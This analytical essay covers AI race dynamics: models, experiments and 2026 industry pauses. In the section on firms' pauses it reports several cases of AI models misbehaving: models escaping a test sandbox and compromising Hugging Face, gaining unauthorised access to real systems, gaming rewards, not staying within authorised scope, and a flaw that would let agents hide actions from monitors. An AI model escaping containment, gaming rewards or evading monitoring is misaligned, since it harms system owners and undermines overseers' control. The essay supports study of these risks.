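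A leader that stops deploying general systems removes the laggard's fear of losing the market, but also its chance to learn whether the technology is safe without deploying first. A calculation with simplified payoffs shows how either effect can dominate. Two firms have the same underlying technology, which is unsafe with probability 0.3. A safe market is worth 1 per period, an unsafe deployment causes a loss of 3, and firms that deploy together split the gain or loss equally.

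If the leader deploys early, a laggard that joins it expects −0.1 in the first period and 0.35 in the second, a total of 0.25. A laggard that waits learns whether the technology is safe and earns 0.7 times its share of the later market. It therefore waits if that share is 40%, because waiting is worth 0.28, but joins the leader if the share is 20%, because waiting is then worth only 0.14.

Now suppose that the leader exits. The laggard expects 0.5 from deploying early on its own. Waiting is worth 1.6*q* − 0.9, where *q* is the probability that its own tests give the right answer, so it waits only if the tests are at least 87.5% accurate. This leads to opposite responses:

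- A laggard that had been rushing, with tests that are 95% accurate, now waits. The chance that anyone releases an unsafe system falls from 30% to 1.5%.
- A laggard that had been waiting to see what happened to the leader, with tests that are 80% accurate, now deploys early itself. The chance of an unsafe release remains 30%.

The second laggard becomes less careful because the leader stopped, as the temptation view predicts. But it has no rival left to overtake, and its motive is to learn.

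Choi and colleagues also identify a race driven by the fear of missing out, in which each firm deploys early because it expects the other to, though both would wait if each expected the other to wait. This can happen when a firm learns more from its own tests than from its rival's deployment. A leader that publicly ruled out early deployment would remove that fear, and its rival would lose little by not seeing the results of the leader's early deployment.

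How much the lessons matter depends on the form of restraint. A leader that freezes can keep its current general systems in use, so its rivals continue to learn from accidents and misuse at that level, although not at higher ones. A leader that withdraws its general systems ends those lessons too. Narrow systems would still provide some, but probably fewer about loss of control over general AI. Either leader could continue safety research and share the results, which would help a laggard as safety spillovers do in Gan's calculations.

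The model covers only disasters that a firm can stop by withdrawing its product. If the first unsafe deployment were irreversible, nobody could use it as an experiment, and losing the leader's lessons would matter much less than losing its competitive pressure.

### How much of the racing comes from the contest

A leader's exit can reduce only the part of its rivals' haste that comes from competing with it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how large that part might be. It models a takeoff over the same span of AI progress as Gan's calculations. Three equal labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, and slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up.

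A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. With *N* labs, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs, the requirement is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab takes account of only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

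Racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 6% under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them. Removing the contest, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, would reduce the chance to 12% and close 91% of the gap. But if each lab is first made to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. In a version where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

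The contest's share is large partly because the paper assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ to make that an equilibrium. The other two motives are weak in the model, so the contest has to account for the rest of that spending. If labs hurry mainly because of investors, ideology or the wish to earn money sooner, a leader's exit should bring less relief than the model predicts.

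Even if the contest explains most of the haste, one lab's exit does not end the contest, because the remaining labs still compete with each other. How much the exit helps depends on how much danger each lab contributes. If the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, going from three labs to two cuts the research share from 50% to 11% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, the requirement falls only from 8.3% to 7.5% when one of three labs leaves. When one of four leaves, it rises from 8.0% to 8.3%, so the remaining labs race slightly harder, although total risk still falls.

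The paper also calculates what happens when one of three labs cuts its own capability research almost to nothing, which is close to narrow-only restraint. Its two rivals reduce their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is only about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Small amounts of restraint can make rivals speed up. When one lab slows down, the others are more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But a head start may also improve their odds by more than before, because the contest among those still racing is closer. With three equal labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value. With four, the prize has to be worth more than eight times the rest. With two labs, the other always slows down.

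A leader might also publish its capability findings when it leaves. If every lab published everything at once, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the speed of the common rule. One lab publishing alone would not achieve this. If the leader's findings helped all rivals equally, their odds against each other would stay the same, but they would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. In the paper's variants where takeoff takes 9 or 12 months at the standard research share, instead of 18, labs spend 95% on capability research, the maximum possible. The findings could therefore make the remaining labs hurry more, even though they had lost a competitor.

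### Restraint as an example to copy

In all these models, developers work out their best reply, whereas in evolutionary models they copy whatever seems to work for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and sometimes imitate a more successful one. A Safe developer pays a cost in each round and advances at speed 1. An Unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at speed *s* > 1, but loses everything with probability *p*. Their main example uses the same per-round payoffs as the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

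In a short race, the prize matters much more than what developers earn along the way. Two Safe developers share the prize, two Unsafe ones share it sooner but may lose it, and an Unsafe developer always beats a Safe one to it. If the prize per round is 1, the payoffs to the first developer named are:

| Pair | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 1/2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe against Safe | (1 − *p*)*s* |
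| Unsafe against Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, everyone is better off if all developers are Safe, but imitation favours Safe only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* is between the two thresholds, all developers would prefer a safe race, but copying the most successful developers leads to an unsafe one.

Under these payoffs, developers start to copy Safe ones only once enough of the population is Safe. At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.9, Safe developers earn more than Unsafe ones once they make up about 18% of the population. This threshold rises to 43% at a probability of 0.8 and 82% at 0.7. Below a probability of about 0.67, Safe developers earn less whatever their share. A single Safe developer among Unsafe ones never wins a prize in a short race, so its rivals have no reason to imitate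 it.

This assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race on networks. On a grid where each developer has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in both short and long races.

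The payoffs suggest a reason, if developers compare their total earnings from all their races. At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.6, where Safe could not spread in a uniform population, a well-connected Unsafe developer earns 0.6 from each race against a Safe neighbour. This drops to 0.3 once the neighbour copies it. A well-connected Safe developer earns nothing from Unsafe neighbours, but 0.5 from each one that becomes Safe. Being copied therefore makes the Safe developer more attractive to imitate and the Unsafe developer less so. The Safe developer needs some Safe neighbours to begin with, or it earns too little for anyone to copy it.

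Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that well-designed interventions on a minority of participants could influence a whole population. This gives some support to the idea that an influential leader can spread safe conduct, but an intervention usually comes from outside and could pay the minority for caution or penalise it for recklessness. A leader that restrains itself bears the whole disadvantage alone. The simulations also involve between 100 and 1,024 developers, whereas the race to AGI has only a handful of serious developers, who can watch each other closely and need not rely on imitation.

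Narrow-only restraint differs from the Safe strategy in these models because a Safe developer still competes for the prize, and rivals can see it win. A leader that gives up general AI cannot win that prize, so rivals would copy its policy only if its narrow systems made it visibly prosperous. This is more plausible in a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. In Han and colleagues' example with a disaster probability of 0.6, Unsafe developers dominate a short race, but Safe developers and those who copy their opponent's last move take over in a long one. If the leader's departure pushed AGI far into the future, it could therefore favour careful rivals even if none of them copied the leader. If the laggards were close behind, the race would remain short and developers would still imitate the fastest among them.

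## Laboratory races

The models described so far make assumptions about how rivals respond to a leader. Researchers can test these assumptions in experiments, where they set the rules of a race and watch what people do when a rival is careful or reckless, ahead or behind. The closest test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. Han also worked on the evolutionary models of Safe and Unsafe developers.

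### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random to play companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. As in the two-company game described earlier, Unsafe paid 1.4 more units per round, and the winner's prize was 100 units, here worth £2. Tied players split the prize. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

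Each player's private risk equalled the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, faced this risk. A loser kept the earnings from each round, however often they chose Unsafe.

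Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards.

### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. The first was that participants would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but the average participant chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both. The second was that appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, would predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

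Participants chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, under the 10% cap. One of the paper's captions reverses the direction, but its table of averages is clear. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how people had behaved in the other two. About 70% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, the cap makes no significant difference.

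The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous choice. In the model with the most predictors, the coefficient on a rival's Unsafe choice is 0.61 (p = 0.002, so an estimate this large would be very unlikely if there were no real link). If a participant who had just played Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, that chance would be 65% after the rival played Unsafe.

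This estimate falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in a model that gives each pair its own baseline, but the link may still be real. Pairs were strangers matched at random, so apart from the cap, the two players would share a habit mainly because of how their race had gone. Part of a pair's baseline may therefore reflect reciprocity that began early in the race.

Participants who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. That link is only marginally significant once the model includes the rival's moves and the players' positions.

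The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the raw choices, participants who trailed chose Unsafe more often than those who led. But in the regressions, being ahead lowers the chance of choosing Unsafe only if both players have just played Safe. In that case, the coefficient per step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048) in a specification that includes the participant's opening move, and −0.238 (p = 0.113) without it. If a participant has just chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply that a lead makes another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. A simpler model, which gives position the same effect regardless of the previous round, also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play.

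Players who often choose Unsafe tend to be in front, because it moves them faster. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a later analysis of the same data, found that winners in the experiment chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This makes it hard to tell whether a lead changes how people play or results from how they were already playing.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. Since losers faced no risk, a player who had given up on the prize would do best to choose Unsafe every time and collect the extra 1.4 units. The results therefore don't show whether trailing players chose Unsafe to catch up or because they had given up.

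Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals' moves and positions after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they describe these findings as exploratory. Even the fullest model explains little of the variation, scoring 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 would be excellent.

### When the leader plays Safe

The results suggest that a leader's restraint would make a rival more careful, mostly through reciprocity. Suppose both players have been choosing Unsafe, and the rival is one step behind with a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe again. If the leader plays Safe for one round, that chance falls to about 43% in the fullest model. Playing Safe also cuts the leader's lead by half a step, which in this situation raises the rival's chance of choosing Unsafe by about two points.

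Losing the lead has the opposite effect if both players have just played Safe. A rival with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe while one step behind would have a 43% chance after drawing level. In this case, both the leader's example and its shrinking lead point towards more care from the rival.

These calculations treat associations as causes. A leader's Safe choice may have been a response to an earlier Safe choice by the rival, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the effect of one round on the next.

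The payoffs also give a rival a strong reason to exploit a leader that always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, a rival that also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 units. If it plays Unsafe in only one round, it wins by half a step. Under the 90% cap, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback, so its expected payoff is about 99 units. A close laggard had the same opportunity against a fully careful leader in the basic contest.

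Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies to interpret what people did. Two, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, ignore the rival. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. As in Han's earlier models, players tend to imitate whoever earns more. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because of the single Unsafe choice described above. Under the 90% cap, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy each other.

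This result favours a freeze over an exit because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only a leader that can resume can respond to a rival's recklessness.

However, the model fits the data only loosely. With strong imitation, it predicts Unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% under the three caps, while the observed averages were 64%, 56% and 56%. Its predictions come close only when it assumes that players imitate success weakly and often switch strategy at random.

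The experiment's larger limitation for studying restraint is that nobody could leave the race. A player who chose Safe in every round advanced one step each time and could still win. This resembles a commitment to full safety, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about exit. Setbacks also affected only the player who suffered them. If a disaster would strike both players, a rival would have an extra reason to be careful, but a careful leader would also have more to lose from the rival's recklessness.

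### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study in which language models play the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each produced 60 records of play, which the researchers compared with the records of 340 human participants. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, while the models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the human rate.

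Players with similar averages followed different patterns of moves. Pham and colleagues grouped records with similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. The researchers also measured how much each feature of the race helped to predict the next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players.

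Because each model raced against a copy of itself, these results can suggest reciprocity where there is none. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk cap was low and almost never when it was high, and so did its copy. The rival's last move carried 43% of the weight for this model, which looks like strong reciprocity, but the move merely indicated which cap applied.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players. With no description of its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as the fear of falling behind would predict. It chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. When the researchers described its company's executive as tolerant of risk, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and trailing players 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that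 the reversal reflects a selection problem that also affects the human data, because frequent Unsafe play puts a player in front.

Among the models that the researchers tested with these character descriptions at all six levels of risk tolerance, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

A model may also choose its moves with a poor grasp of the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. This shows that a model can produce plausible moves without following the race, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small, older model, so its result does not show that the other seven misunderstood the game.

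The replication can therefore show that the same incentives produce very different conduct depending on who is playing and how the game is described. A leader's restraint would strongly affect a player that copies its rival but have very little effect on one that responds mainly to the gap between them. The replication cannot show which type of player a real laboratory resembles. Pham and colleagues do not treat language models as substitutes for human participants, and the models had no money, investors or reputation at stake.

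### Risk-taking by contestants who trail

Other contests offer better evidence on how position affects risk, though none involves dangerous technology. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier tournament experiments and find that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward.

The most detailed field evidence comes from weightlifting. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and must announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight adds more to the athlete's score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announcement therefore shows how much risk an athlete means to take, separately from whether the lift succeeds.

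Athletes announced heavier weights as they fell from first place to sixth, and then progressively lighter ones further down. Beyond seventeenth place, their announcements did not differ significantly from the leader's. The estimates in the table compare the same athlete at different stages of one competition. The last column, calculated from these estimates, shows how much an athlete's announcement would change if the leader left and everyone else moved up one place.

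| Place before the attempt | Extra weight compared with first place | Change if the leader left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 kg | −0.40 kg |
| 4 | 0.74 kg | −0.24 kg |
| 6 | 0.89 kg | −0.07 kg |
| 7 | 0.83 kg | +0.06 kg |
| 11 | 0.64 kg | +0.13 kg |
| 13 | 0.56 kg | +0.03 kg |

The runner-up would relax most, because they would now be in front with a position to protect. The athlete in fourth place would also relax noticeably, because they would move into the medals. Most athletes below sixth place would take slightly more risk as the leaders came within reach, although the estimates are uncertain by about 0.1 kg. Both intuitions about restraint therefore hold in the same contest, since it relieves rivals near the front and tempts those who had been too far back.

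The size of these effects depends on the method, but the inverted-U shape appears with every method Genakos and Pagliero use. When they allow for the influence of earlier attempts on an athlete's rank, the peak at sixth place rises to at least 1.8 kg, half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The inverted U also fits the frustrated but capable laggard described in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

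The parallel with AI is imperfect. An athlete who fails a lift harms nobody else, and three places win medals, whereas AGI might have a single winner. AGI has so few serious contenders that all those behind the leader might be close enough to the front to take extra risks. Rank is also a poor measure of distance, since the second of five firms could be years behind the first.

The pattern does not appear in every contest. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* uses a natural experiment in which professional teams started from unequal positions. The data did not support the theoretical prediction that trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose.

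### Contestants who give up

A laggard that has given up is neither racing recklessly nor making progress, so a leader that stops could bring it back into the race. The weightlifters far down the ranking only partly fit this description, because they took no more risk than the leader but kept competing. Giving up is easier to observe in patent-race experiments, where a player can stop investing altogether.

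Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired participants in races to reach a target level of knowledge and win a prize. In each period, a player could invest zero, one or two units of effort, and two units cost more than three times as much as one. If both players invested, each also gained a point of knowledge from the other's work. Each participant played ten races, starting some level with their opponent and others ahead or behind.

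In this game's equilibrium, a follower two or more points behind invests nothing, and the leader then drops to the lower level of effort. Tied players both invest as much as they can. Participants' behaviour broadly matched these predictions. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, and players who started behind won least often.

Exit and a freeze would probably have opposite effects in such a race. If the leader exited, the remaining player would have no rival to outrun and could advance at the lower level of effort. If the leader froze, a follower that had given up would have a reason to start investing again and could draw level. If the leader then resumed, the two would be tied, which is when effort is highest. The freeze might also slow the follower, because it would stop the two from learning from each other. Kassab and Xie found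 that players invested more after a round in which they had done so.

Players in patent race experiments cannot cut safety, so the results show when a trailing player speeds up but not whether it would skip precautions to do so.

The evidence that laggards give up is also mixed. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo 2002) tested an older theory of patent races in which progress depends partly on luck. Leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind, and the race did not become a monopoly as the gap widened. Luck may explain some of the difference from Kassab and Xie's results, because a follower who might get lucky has a reason to persist. If AI progress is similarly unpredictable, fewer laggards will have given up when the leader stops, so its restraint can bring fewer back into the race.

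Kassab and Xie summarise two other experiments relevant to how long shared restraint lasts and how laggards respond to competition. In Silipo's 2005 experiment, players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. In a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition in the product market led tied players to invest more and laggards to invest less. If a leader's departure softened competition, distant laggards might therefore spend more, while close rivals could slow down.

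## What AI firms have done when a competitor held back

No leading AI developer seems to have given up general AI for narrow systems, so the only real examples are of milder restraint: pauses in training, delayed models and limited releases. Most come from OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. These were partial freezes that lasted weeks, and rivals had good reason to expect the firms to resume. In the earlier freeze example, a laggard that is almost certain the leader will return acts as if the leader were still racing, so large reactions from rivals would be surprising.

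### What the firms held back

Most of the pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both firms then suspended some of their reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

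OpenAI described its measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Straits Times reported a later pause at OpenAI in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and ABC News reported a delay at Meta in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The table lists these cases.

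| Firm | What it held back | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted, with some smaller runs still on hold |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Some weeks in August | Resumed with new rules for testers |
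| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Meta | Release of its Muse agent | Several months | Launched in September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | From September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |

OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

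OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a two-week pause is short compared with the gaps between developers. In Gan's scenario, a laggard six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts completely. Two weeks is about 4% of that time, and OpenAI halted only part of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

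### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's

OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest competitors, so a reaction should be easiest to see between them. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios reports that a week later Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

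Anthropic's pause was probably not a response to OpenAI's, though it seemed to follow within two weeks, as the relief view would predict. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training after the July incidents, kept it paused for several weeks and had resumed most of it by the end of August, so the pause probably began before OpenAI announced its own. Both firms seem to have held back at about the same time, for similar reasons, and to have told the public afterwards.

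OpenAI influenced Anthropic mainly by disclosing details of its accident. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted the investigation in which it found its own incidents, and showed that it should harden the sandbox itself. The two firms then built similar defences. OpenAI's new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic built a comparable tool, which blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Choi and colleagues' model also includes learning from a rival's mishaps, but the lessons come from products already on the market.

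Anthropic also slowed itself earlier in the year, when no rival was pausing. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and reinstated those only after fixing them. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The August pause fits this pattern of reacting to its own problems. There is no similar summer in which Anthropic had the same accidents while OpenAI kept training, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's restraint added anything.

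There is no clear support for the temptation view either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, soon after OpenAI's pause. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged that the model had probably finished training well before, and that Anthropic had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. Developers prepare a model for months, so a launch soon after a rival's pause is weak evidence that the developer rushed to exploit it. Shortened testing would be better evidence, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

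Staff may have influenced the firms as much as rivals did. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. None of the race models includes the motive to retain staff, which could lead a firm to slow down even when its rivals are racing.

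### Meta during the pauses

Meta was behind its main rivals in 2026, by its own account. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Meta's previous generation of models had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on". He would not say whether its next large model would reach the frontier. Meta therefore comes closest to the laggard in the race models.

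On 10 August, three days after OpenAI slowed Astra, Zuckerberg said that Meta would again release models whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes them as the largest American open-source models. Zuckerberg announced one called Muse Glimmer and said a version of the foundational model Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks. Axios had reported the plan in April, so the timing does not show that Meta was responding to OpenAI's slowdown. In the same announcement, he said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and check whether they were met.

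In the interview, Zuckerberg objected to labs training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". He did not name any firm. He worried that a few labs would control something very capable, and wanted to give many people access instead. His objection suggests that if a leader keeps training but withholds its best model, rivals might assume it has a hidden lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and see no reason to relax. The objection would be weaker against a leader that had stopped building general systems, provided that rivals could verify this.

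### Matching and refusing Amodei's proposal

Amodei's essay of 12 September committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He thought that coordinating the pace of development would give developers time without them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead, and that outside evaluators were the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

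Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the idea "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed embedded evaluators and deliberate pacing but warned against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. President Trump was less receptive to Amodei's request to governments. He wanted to keep the American lead because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to the models' assumption of high enmity.

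Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one developer matching another's unilateral step. The pledge concerns oversight by evaluators, though, which need not slow a firm down. In the models, a laggard hesitates to copy a careful leader because taking care would slow it down, so the measures that slow a firm least are the easiest to match. Evaluators matter mainly because they could shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

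Anthropic acted on its pledge in stages. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by 15 October it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and METR is to publish its risk assessments.

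METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They reported several on 22 October, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They found the weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, probably before Altman's pledge, so the findings are little evidence of whether he has kept it.

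Meanwhile, the firms whose leaders had endorsed pacing kept releasing products. International Business Times lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Claude Haiku 5.5 and a new ChatGPT interface on 7 October, and a workplace agent from Google on 8 October. Haiku 5.5 is a cheap model and the agent builds on existing systems, so neither is evidence that the frontier was moving faster, but both show that supporting a slower frontier did not mean giving up customers to rivals.

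In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the finding cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards, but it does show how large a speed-up pacing would have to reverse. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company redacted the causes of the speed-up from METR's report partly because they could show others how to go faster. Openness about safety can therefore conflict with keeping rivals slow. Gangwar reported that by December Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model, so rivals have had almost no time to respond.

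Zuckerberg declined to join a coordinated slowdown. He posted his reasons on 15 September, and ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in full. He argued that a lab that neglects alignment (making models act as intended) will fall behind because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that labs face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had already delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He added that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other labs could simply do the same. He said they could also follow Meta in spending most of their computing power on serving people instead of on AI that improves itself.

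Race models assume that safety slows a developer down, so its care depends on its competitive position. If Zuckerberg is right that safety is part of what makes a product competitive, this basic assumption is wrong, and a leader's restraint should not affect how careful its rivals are. His argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions. It is weaker for catastrophes too large for any court to compensate and for accidents during internal training, which customers never see. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing.

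Zuckerberg reasoned differently about children's safety in the interview with Alex Heath that The Next Web reported. He wanted YouTube and TikTok to accept the same limits on teenagers' use as Meta, because he thought restricting Instagram alone would only send teenagers to its rivals. Amodei makes much the same argument for coordinating the pace of AI.

### Policies that depend on a rival's position

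Some developers' safety policies take competitors into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, once included a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

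The company reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world might end up less safe. The same problem appeared in the basic contest, where a leader's exit can let a less careful developer win. Amodei had given a similar reason in January. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

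Anthropic's new rule closely resembles the leader's choice in the basic contest, where the leader steadily adds precautions as its lead grows, until it takes all of them. Anthropic's policy has a single threshold instead of a steady increase. The company may pause if it has a significant lead, but it doesn't promise to pause without one. The model describes what a self-interested developer would do, whereas Anthropic presents its rule as the safer choice for everyone.

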